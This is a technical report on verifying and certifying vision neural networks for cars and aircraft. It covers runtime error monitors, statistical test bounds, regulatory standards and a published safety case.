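This guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original network's single answer. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a certain confidence, and high confidence takes many runs. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 1,000 runs in succession take 10 seconds, which is too slow for braking. The proof also requires that changes add up, so that brightening by 10 and then by 20 is the same as brightening by 30. This fails when pixels reach their maximum. Each rotation also blurs the picture slightly, so the proof must allow for the difference between two successive rotations and a single one.

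Both methods apply only to operations on pixels, so neither covers nightfall or a pedestrian turning round.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, treat the camera and network as a source of errors instead of describing the images. They measure how often each error occurs and ask whether the whole system remains safe. One of their two case studies is a simulated car that estimates its position from images with a neural network and must gain momentum in a valley to climb a hill.

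One method divides the car's possible positions and speeds into a limited number of states. It then uses recorded runs to calculate a range for the probability of each network estimate in each state. For example, the probability that the network reports the correct section of the valley might be between 90% and 96%. A program then finds the combination of probabilities within these ranges that is worst for the car, which gives a lower bound on the chance of a safe run.

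The bound holds only while the error rates stay within their ranges, and a change in light or surroundings could push them out. Peper and colleagues collect new runs where the system will be used and calculate the probability that the new error rates are still within those ranges. If the bound is 95% and that probability is 90%, the chance of a safe run is at least 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 86%. If the new surroundings cause very different errors, the probability falls towards zero, and so does the guaranteed chance of a safe run.

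This makes the assumption about surroundings measurable, unlike the pixel-based proofs. But the method also requires a known controller, known rules of motion and few enough states to list. The state of a car in a valley is only its position and speed, while a street can contain any number of pedestrians, each with their own position, speed and posture.

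## Can a monitor tell when the network should not be trusted?

Tests before release cannot cover every condition a vehicle will encounter, so many designs add a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the network's output can be trusted. Most monitors calculate a score for each image and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The vehicle can then slow down, rely on another sensor or hand over control.

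### Four ways to score an image

The simplest score is the highest class probability. A classifier calculates a number sᵢ for each class and turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The monitor raises an alarm if even the most likely class has a low probability. The energy score uses only the denominator:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Energy is high when the evidence for every class is weak. Suppose a network gives "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" the values 8, 2 and 1 for one image, and 3, −3 and −4 for another. The differences between the classes are the same, so "pedestrian" has a probability of 99.7% both times. The energy rises from −8 to −3 because the second image provides less evidence for all three classes.

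A distance score compares the image's features with those of the training images. If z is the feature vector, μₖ the average vector for class k and C the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary within classes, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

D² = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

When the features vary independently, this is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. A deviation of 2 adds 16 to the sum if the variance is 0.25, but only 1 if the variance is 4.

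A team can also train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, use five networks that differ only in their random starting weights. If qₘ is the output of network m, and q̄ is the average output of all M networks, their score is

U = (1/M) Σₘ ‖qₘ‖² − ‖q̄‖².

If five networks estimate a distance as 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 metres, the variance of their estimates, U, is 0.4. If they estimate 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 metres, U is 18. But if all five make the same mistake, U is zero. This could happen often, since nearly all the poses that fooled one network in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment also fooled networks of different designs.

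### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a network gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong. The monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for images the network gets right and 2 for images it gets wrong.

| Alarm above | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 2 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 225 |

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad image has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Here it is 92%, but with a threshold of 1 and ten frames a second, the monitor would raise more than one false alarm every second and still miss 16% of the errors.

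In their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) argue that a low rate of missed bad inputs matters more for safety than a high AUROC. They also warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. They recommend that developers specify an acceptable false alarm rate at a required detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

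### What invariant features hide

Monitors that use the network's own features face a conflict with invariance. Suppose a feature f stays the same when the light changes, so that f(g(x)) = f(x). Any score m calculated only from f then satisfies

m(f(g(x))) = m(f(x)),

and no threshold can separate noon from dusk. If the classifier also uses only f, its answer does not change either, so the missing alarm does no harm to recognition. It still matters if the operational design domain (ODD) ends at dusk, because the vehicle then has to notice nightfall even if its pedestrian detector still works.

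A loss of selectivity is more dangerous. If a person in dark clothing on an unlit road produces the same features as an empty road, the detector misses the person and, for the same reason, the monitor scores the image as an ordinary empty road and raises no alarm.

Features in real networks are rarely exactly invariant, so some trace of the change usually remains. Whether a monitor responds to it depends on how the score weights the features. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of skin lesions without ink marks, then tested whether monitors could detect pictures with ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the 40 detection methods tested across seven benchmarks did worse when a mark's colour differed from that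 of the region the classifier relied on. Recolouring marks in the same pictures helped rule out other differences between the images as the cause.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes move the features in directions where they already vary widely. The Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so it increases only slightly even when the colour changes a lot. Removing these directions from the features reduced the effect for several methods. The images were medical and industrial, but the same reasoning could apply to road cameras. Training on varied lighting would make a detector more robust, but might also make this distance less sensitive to unusual light.

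Training a network to detect unfamiliar objects can make it worse at recognising familiar ones in new conditions. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) analyses training that makes a network give low probabilities to objects outside its classes. If the training images of those objects resemble familiar objects in new conditions, the network becomes uncertain about the familiar objects too. A network trained to be unsure about postboxes might become less sure about pedestrians in fog. The paper proves that, for monitors based on the highest class probability, the lower bound on the error in new conditions rises as the network does better on the detection objective.

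### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Hodge and colleagues take an example from earlier work: a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should still avoid obstacles under a black ceiling. A monitor that stops the robot there has correctly detected an unfamiliar image, but the alarm is useless. Conversely, a network can misidentify an object in an image that closely resembles its training data.

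Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers equate "in-distribution" with "safe" and "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe". They also found that most research examines how unfamiliar data affects the network rather than whether the resulting errors endanger the whole system. Caution about unfamiliar conditions is still justified, because the evidence in a safety case applies only to the conditions assumed in it.

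Researchers disagree on what a monitor should detect. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies count familiar objects in new light or weather as in-distribution because the classifier ought to handle them, while others count them as out-of-distribution. A monitor that raises an alarm for every foggy image would score well under the second definition and badly under the first.

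Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common scores cannot reliably detect unfamiliar images either. A familiar object can also produce high uncertainty, for example when it is mostly hidden, and an unfamiliar object can have features close to those of a known class. They find that larger models and more data do not remove these errors.

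### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

A monitor's usefulness therefore depends on how many of the network's errors it catches. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues measured this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 0.7.

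They compared three monitors:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the limits for a normal approach. It relies on other sensors, not on the image.
- An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
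- A feature monitor checks the values in the network's last layer before the output. It rejects an image if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

The percentages below are shares of all test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
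|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Feature | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, but the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors and left the rate at 20.2%. The feature monitor alone achieved most of the improvement while rejecting far fewer correct images. The ODD monitor, however, is meant to enforce the limits of use, even where the network is right. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

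They then degraded the images with five of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes, because the aircraft's position stayed the same. The next table gives the shares of wrong and correct images that each of the other monitors rejected.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Image monitor: wrong / correct rejected | Feature monitor: wrong / correct rejected |
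|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted glass, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

In dense fog, the image monitor rejected nearly every image, although the network was still right 71% of the time. The monitor detected that the images were unfamiliar but could not distinguish the network's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Dario and colleagues accept this because such conditions are rare and their operational design domain excludes fog, but it would be a serious limitation for an aircraft that had to land in fog.

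In strong noise, the feature monitor rejected images the network got right far more often than images it got wrong. One possible reason is that the monitor checks the values behind each box the network outputs. When the network misses the runway, there may be no box to check, so this kind of monitor could be weakest at catching missed objects, which are the most serious error in pedestrian detection.

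### Widening the safety margin

A system can also respond gradually to uncertainty instead of accepting or rejecting each image. Yun and Azizan's ATOM-CBF changes a vehicle's commands as little as possible while steering it clear of an obstacle, and allows for a larger error as the uncertainty score U rises:

margin = ‖φ × U‖.

Here φ consists of two ratios, one for distance and one for direction. Each is the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty in a set of ordinary measurements, excluding outliers. If the distance ratio is 0.1 metres per unit of uncertainty, an uncertainty score of 3 allows for an error of 0.3 metres, and a score of 20 allows for 2 metres. The method assumes that roughly the same ratios apply in new conditions, which ordinary measurements cannot confirm.

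Yun and Azizan compared disagreement among five networks with SCOD, which estimates uncertainty from a single trained network. They ran 1,000 trials with each method in simulation, where a model racing car with lidar had learned to locate small round obstacles and then had to pass large square, triangular or star-shaped ones.

| Margin | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
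| None | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Based on SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Based on disagreement | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Disagreement detected unfamiliar measurements better than SCOD, with an AUROC of 0.997 compared with 0.956. But its scores rose so much that the car stopped in two thirds of the trials. With SCOD, the true distance to the obstacle was within the calculated margin only 21% of the time, so the lack of collisions does not show that the margins were correct.

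In a second simulation, a camera-equipped four-legged robot trained on spheres in clear conditions and then encountered a cube in artificial fog. Using either score reduced collisions from 97 of 100 trials to none. The robot had no goal to reach, so standing still would have counted as success. Both simulations had a single stationary obstacle of known size, and Yun and Azizan claim no formal guarantee for unfamiliar measurements.

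### Acting on the worst plausible case

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) presents a method for correcting the perception module's output before it reaches the controller. A second network learns from about 5,000 pairs of estimated and true states which true states could correspond to each estimate. The controller then acts on the riskiest of them. If the module reports a car 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anywhere from 18 to 33 metres, the controller responds as if the car were 18 metres away.

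They tested the method on simulated cruise control and lane keeping, with three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the learned perception module. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe combinations safe, and on average these runs took 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

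Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe if the true state is always among the predicted ones and a command that is safe for the riskiest predicted state is also safe for the others. In their test data, the predicted states included the true one only 91.2% of the time, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where it was missing. The second network also learned from 20 kinds of simulated weather, so its success is weak evidence that it would work in conditions absent from its data.

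### What a monitor needs in order to help

An alarm has to come early enough to act on. If a monitor waits for five suspicious frames at ten frames a second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres before the alarm, half its braking distance in the earlier example. Yun and Azizan note that switching to a backup controller can fail because the alarm comes too late. Tesla's monitor for degraded visibility gave some drivers no warning until just before a crash. Running five networks also takes about five times the computation of running one. Hodge and colleagues found that few studies report how long their detectors take, and even fewer report the worst case.

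The vehicle also needs something safe to do after the alarm. A landing aircraft may be able to climb away and try again if it has enough fuel and the pilot or another system can fly it. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. A backup that uses the same network to find a place to stop may fail along with it.

The monitor must also work in the conditions where the network fails. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of images and its monitor misses 10% of those errors, so that undetected errors occur on 0.1% of images. In glare, the same network might be wrong on half the images and the monitor might miss 90% of those errors, leaving undetected errors on 45% of images. Developers therefore need to measure missed errors separately for each condition, as with recognition.

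A monitor is less likely to fail at the same time as the network if it uses information that the network's features leave out. A light sensor can detect nightfall even if the features do not change, although its reading does not show whether the network has missed someone. Radar can give more direct evidence of an error if it detects an object where the camera network detects only empty road. The disagreement does not show which of the two is wrong, but the car can slow down while it gathers more evidence.

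## What do certification rules ask for, and can the evidence meet them?

Tests and monitors leave some errors undetected, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable and what evidence would show that a system stays within that limit. In aviation, a regulator decides this before new equipment enters service. In the US, a car maker certifies its own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator checks afterwards.

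Both industries wrote their rules for conventional software, which engineers develop line by line from stated requirements. An inspector can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and check that the tests have run every line. Neither check works for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect pedestrians at dusk", and, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a single test case can achieve 100% code coverage.

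### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. Requirements run down the left arm to the finished component, and the matching tests run up the right. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera-based systems for aircraft, added a second V for the network's data and training, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps:

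1. Engineers derive the network's requirements from those of the aircraft system.
2. They collect and label images and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose candidate designs and performance measures, train the networks and select one.
4. They evaluate that network on the test set and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and check that the conversion has not reduced its performance.
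6. They review independently whether the data met the requirements and whether the team used it correctly, then verify the whole system.

The review in step 6 could catch an empty cell like those in the pedestrian grid. If the requirements written in step 1 mention crouching people at dusk, a reviewer will notice that the team has no pictures of them. Otherwise, the team can complete every step without looking for such pictures.

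EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose Issue 2 appeared in March 2024, turns the process into numbered objectives. EASA describes them as a first usable set and not as definitive guidance. They apply to systems that assist or cooperate with a person. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise three groups that matter for perception:

- **Data:** Applicants define how complete, accurate and well labelled their data has to be, and verify that it is.
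- **Generalisation:** Applicants provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse the network may do on new data.
- **Robustness:** Applicants show that the network meets its targets in all foreseeable conditions, including adverse ones, using independent data.

EASA then commissioned a two-year project from Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis to find out how applicants could meet such objectives. EASA's report on the project, *MLEAP* (2024), identifies more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no method the project team tested could isolate even a few of them. Generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. The team could mostly verify robustness only around particular inputs. They still considered the objectives workable if applicants combine several methods and have experts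 interpret the results.

One of the project's examples was a network that finds damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The team asked what that figure means if we don't know how the other 5% of cases are distributed. The same concern applies to the detector that always missed a van from certain angles.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for consultation in November 2025 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 (Aviacionaldia, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Comments on the first closed in March 2026, but as of September EASA had not published its responses or the second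 proposal, which is to contain requirements for specific areas of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing the technical standard that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could accept. It is called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The committee originally planned to publish it at the end of 2024. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

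The first edition will also leave out the most critical functions. Aviation authorities assign each component a development assurance level according to the harm its failure could cause, from A for catastrophic effects to D for minor ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has agreed only on levels C and D, and that EASA will not initially accept machine learning in components at levels A or B.

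The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. The first was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations for this project and recorded it in an issue paper. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard focuses on how a team develops a network rather than on the finished product. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for the network itself, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. A team can follow a careful process and still produce a network that fails at dusk because its features are not invariant to lighting.

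None of these AI-specific documents is binding yet. For now, an applicant has to agree with the regulator, project by project, on how a network can meet the general airworthiness regulations, which are binding.

### Road standards and the braking rule

Car makers have three voluntary standards that bear on perception, and US law adds a test of the finished car.

| Document | What the manufacturer has to show | Status |
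|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | The system is acceptably safe even though its sensors and software have limits | voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors of AI components do not create an unacceptable risk | voluntary |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | A complete safety case supports the claim that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe | voluntary |
| US safety standard No. 127 (2024) | The car brakes automatically for vehicles and pedestrians in set track tests | federal law, with compliance due from September 2029 as issued |

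ISO 21448 covers accidents in which nothing has broken, such as when a detector misses a crouching person at dusk even though the camera and computer worked as designed. The manufacturer must identify scenarios that could lead to harm, reduce the risk from the known ones and search for unknown ones. It must also set its own criteria for acceptable remaining risk, because the standard gives no figure.

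ISO/PAS 8800 adds concerns specific to AI. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, say it covers unintended vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI components. For the pedestrian detector, the lack of pictures of crouching people at dusk would be a dataset fault that the manufacturer should find and correct.

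UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence, but does not prescribe particular tests. It lists topics that the argument must address or explicitly set aside. An assessor can therefore ask why a manufacturer left out pedestrians who cross the road where there is no zebra crossing, but must still judge whether the answer is good enough.

The US braking standard, by contrast, considers only whether the car avoids hitting the test target, not the training data or the network. Pedestrian tests take place in daylight and in darkness, with both low-beam and high-beam headlamps. The tests in darkness address the weakness that IIHS found on dark roads, but the standard covers only the listed situations, so a car that passes could still fail to brake for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

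### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a network fails on a share p of images. The probability that it gets n independent images all right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were so large that this probability fell below 5%, a test without failures would be surprising. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a network passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails on at most 1 image in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 images. If it fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 47,000 images.

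These figures assume independent images, but successive video frames are not independent. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. If each run of 100 frames shows the same pedestrian in the same light, the recording contains 300 separate encounters. If the network's answer rarely changes within an encounter, the test supports a bound of about 1%, a hundred times weaker than if all 30,000 frames were independent.

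The images also have to come from the conditions of actual use. Suppose 1% of operation takes place in a condition that the test set lacks, such as a low sun in light fog, and the network fails there 20% of the time. This adds

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

to the overall failure rate, which is 20 times the bound of 10⁻⁴. Adding more images from the other 99% would tighten the calculated bound without reducing the actual failure rate. In a truly random sample of 30,000 images from operation, about 300 would show the missing condition and about 60 would reveal failures. The formula is sound, but it cannot correct for a sample that leaves something out.

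### From a safety target to a single image

To apply such a bound, a team first needs to know the network's acceptable failure rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works this out for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. The system uses a CNN to detect whether each camera image contains a "No Entry" sign.

The pilots also watch for the signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with an allowed rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety assessment divides this allowance among the system's parts. The sign detector may miss a sign in at most 1 in 5,000 taxi operations (2 × 10⁻⁴).

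The system gets 12 images of each sign before it has to warn the crew. It confirms a sign if at least 6 images contain a detection, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has the same probability p of a miss and all misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, with the sum from i = 7 to 12.

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124, P is almost exactly the allowed 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at p = 0.1, where P is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a network that misses one image in ten can meet a target of 1 in 5,000.

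This surprisingly lenient requirement assumes that errors on the 12 images are independent, which they are not, because the images show the same sign within a few seconds. If the network missed the sign in either all 12 images or none, P would be 0.1, 500 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the calculation only sets the requirements and that the team must verify them, including the original target for the whole taxi operation, with realistic sequences. This answers the objection only if the team tests whole encounters. By the 3/n rule, the team would need about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign. Measuring the miss rate on single images is much easier, but it does not establish the safety-relevant result, which is how often the system misses a sign over a whole taxi operation.

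Pai also calculates how many images are enough to measure that rate. To keep the difference between measured and true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of independent samples has to satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The true limit is 0.124 and the required rate is 0.1. Pai takes half the difference as a safety margin, so ε is 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001. The test then needs 26,393 images. Because ε is squared, stricter targets need many more images, about 380 million for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The 3/n rule needs far fewer because it applies only to tests with no failures.

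The example leaves out false alarms, objects that resemble the sign, and camera faults. Pai notes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Why generalisation bounds are loose

EASA's objective on generalisation covers both testing and the gap between errors on training images and errors on new ones. Low training error alone is weak evidence that a network will do well on new images, because training selects that network from an enormous number of possible ones for how well it fits the training images.

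The simplest bound allows for every network that training could have produced. If there are H of them and n independent training images, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new images ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If a network has one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 32 million possible networks, so ln H is about 22 million. With one million training images, the added term is about 3.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 110 billion images, even though this network is much smaller than those in the earlier experiments.

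Newer bounds replace H with a measure of the trained network's complexity, such as one based on the size of its weights. These bounds can be much tighter, but the MLEAP team found that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network with a better bound may do worse on new images.

A separate test set avoids the problem. The team chooses the network before opening the test set, so H is 1, ln H is zero and Pai's formula is valid. Pai suggests that the formula could also determine the size of the training set, but that would require the larger ln H term. For deep networks, the most useful "bound" is therefore an ordinary test on enough new images that the team has not used to choose between networks.

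Like held-out accuracy, both kinds of bound apply only to new images from the same distribution as the sample. Cima and colleagues therefore make any performance guarantee conditional on checking that inputs fit the intended distribution.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders can seldom check how the parts fit together. One exception is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a car simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) published both the software and a complete safety case for its network in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*.

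They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the team produces evidence and connects it to a claim. The final argument has roughly this form:

1. The system is safe within its operational design domain (ODD) if the network meets certain requirements.
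2. The data represents the ODD.
3. The network meets the requirements on separate test data.
4. The network still meets them when it runs as part of the system.

SMIRK's radar first detects an object ahead. A YOLOv5 detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, usually badly when they are unfamiliar. If both checks succeed and a collision is imminent, the car brakes.

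The requirements include detecting 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. In 99% of five-image sequences, the network must also miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. This second requirement is stricter if misses are independent, since a network that missed pedestrians in 7% of images would pass only about 96% of sequences. It would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to reach 99%. The sequence requirement is also more relevant to braking, because misses that occur together can make a sequence fail.

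The ODD is deliberately small, essentially a single pedestrian on a straight rural road in clear daylight. This makes a complete argument possible, but much of the argument's strength depends on how the ODD is described. Suppose the description covered people standing, walking and running, but nobody thought of crouching. The team could collect data for every listed posture and pass every test, and the evidence for claims 2 to 4 would look complete.

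If a crouching person then appeared on the road, the detector might not recognise them. If it did, the monitor that prevents unnecessary braking for strange objects might reject the image as unfamiliar, and the car would not brake. SMIRK relies on an attentive driver in such cases, which a driverless car could not do.

Publication lets a reviewer object that crouching belongs in the ODD, but testing the listed conditions cannot show that the list is complete. All the evidence comes from simulation, so it supports the claim only for the simulated car.

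Thomas and Conrad discuss dividing an ODD into many small parts, each with its own requirements, data and tests. This would reveal which combinations of the listed conditions have no data, but it would also multiply the amount of evidence needed. The earlier example of six factors with five values each had 15,625 combinations. Showing a failure rate of at most 1% takes 300 failure-free tests for each combination, or about 4.7 million in total. For a rate of at most 10⁻⁴, the total is about 470 million. A team can reduce these numbers by assuming that some combinations behave alike, but the experiments with unseen combinations show how such assumptions can fail.

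### How regulators work around the gap

Regulators know that testing alone cannot establish that a network has a very low failure rate. They respond mainly by limiting what depends on the network. The altitude adviser and the sign detector both leave the pilot in charge, so their failures have minor consequences and their target failure rates are high enough to verify by testing.

A modest target can also be justified where people do the task badly. Thomas and Conrad cite research suggesting that train drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. A German research project on driverless trains, safe.trAIn, considers a 1% probability of failure per demand appropriate. About 300 independent encounters without a failure would support that figure, compared with 30,000 for a target of 0.01%. The encounters would still have to represent conditions on the railway.

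Thomas and Conrad recommend redundancy for stricter targets, since a single machine-learning component reaches only low levels of safety integrity. A second channel might use another sensor or a conventional algorithm. If two channels each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ of cases. Developers could then test each channel about 300 times instead of running the 30,000 tests needed for the combined rate.

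The saving disappears if both channels have trouble in the same conditions. Suppose each misses 20% of obstacles in a fog that makes up 1% of operation, and about 0.8% otherwise, so that its average is still 1%. Even if their misses are independent within each condition, the combined rate is about

0.99 × 0.008² + 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁴,

which is nearly five times the target. The team therefore has to test both channels together in the difficult conditions. Thomas and Conrad also recommend runtime monitoring, but a monitor has errors of its own that the team must include in the same calculation.

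EASA also expects systems to record data in service, for continuous safety assessment and accident investigations. Service can provide far more encounters than a test campaign. A fleet with 1,000 taxi operations a day would exceed the 15,000 needed for Pai's target in just over two weeks. But many of them would involve the same signs at the same airports, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent encounters.

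Service data also has to reveal misses. If the sign detector misses a sign but the pilot stops anyway, the flight looks normal, and the operator would have to compare the aircraft's position with a map of the signs to discover the failure. No such map exists for pedestrians, so the operator needs another sensor or a person to review recordings. After an update, the retrained network may fail in different conditions from the network that collected the service record. Unless the developer can show that the old evidence still applies, it has to start a new record.
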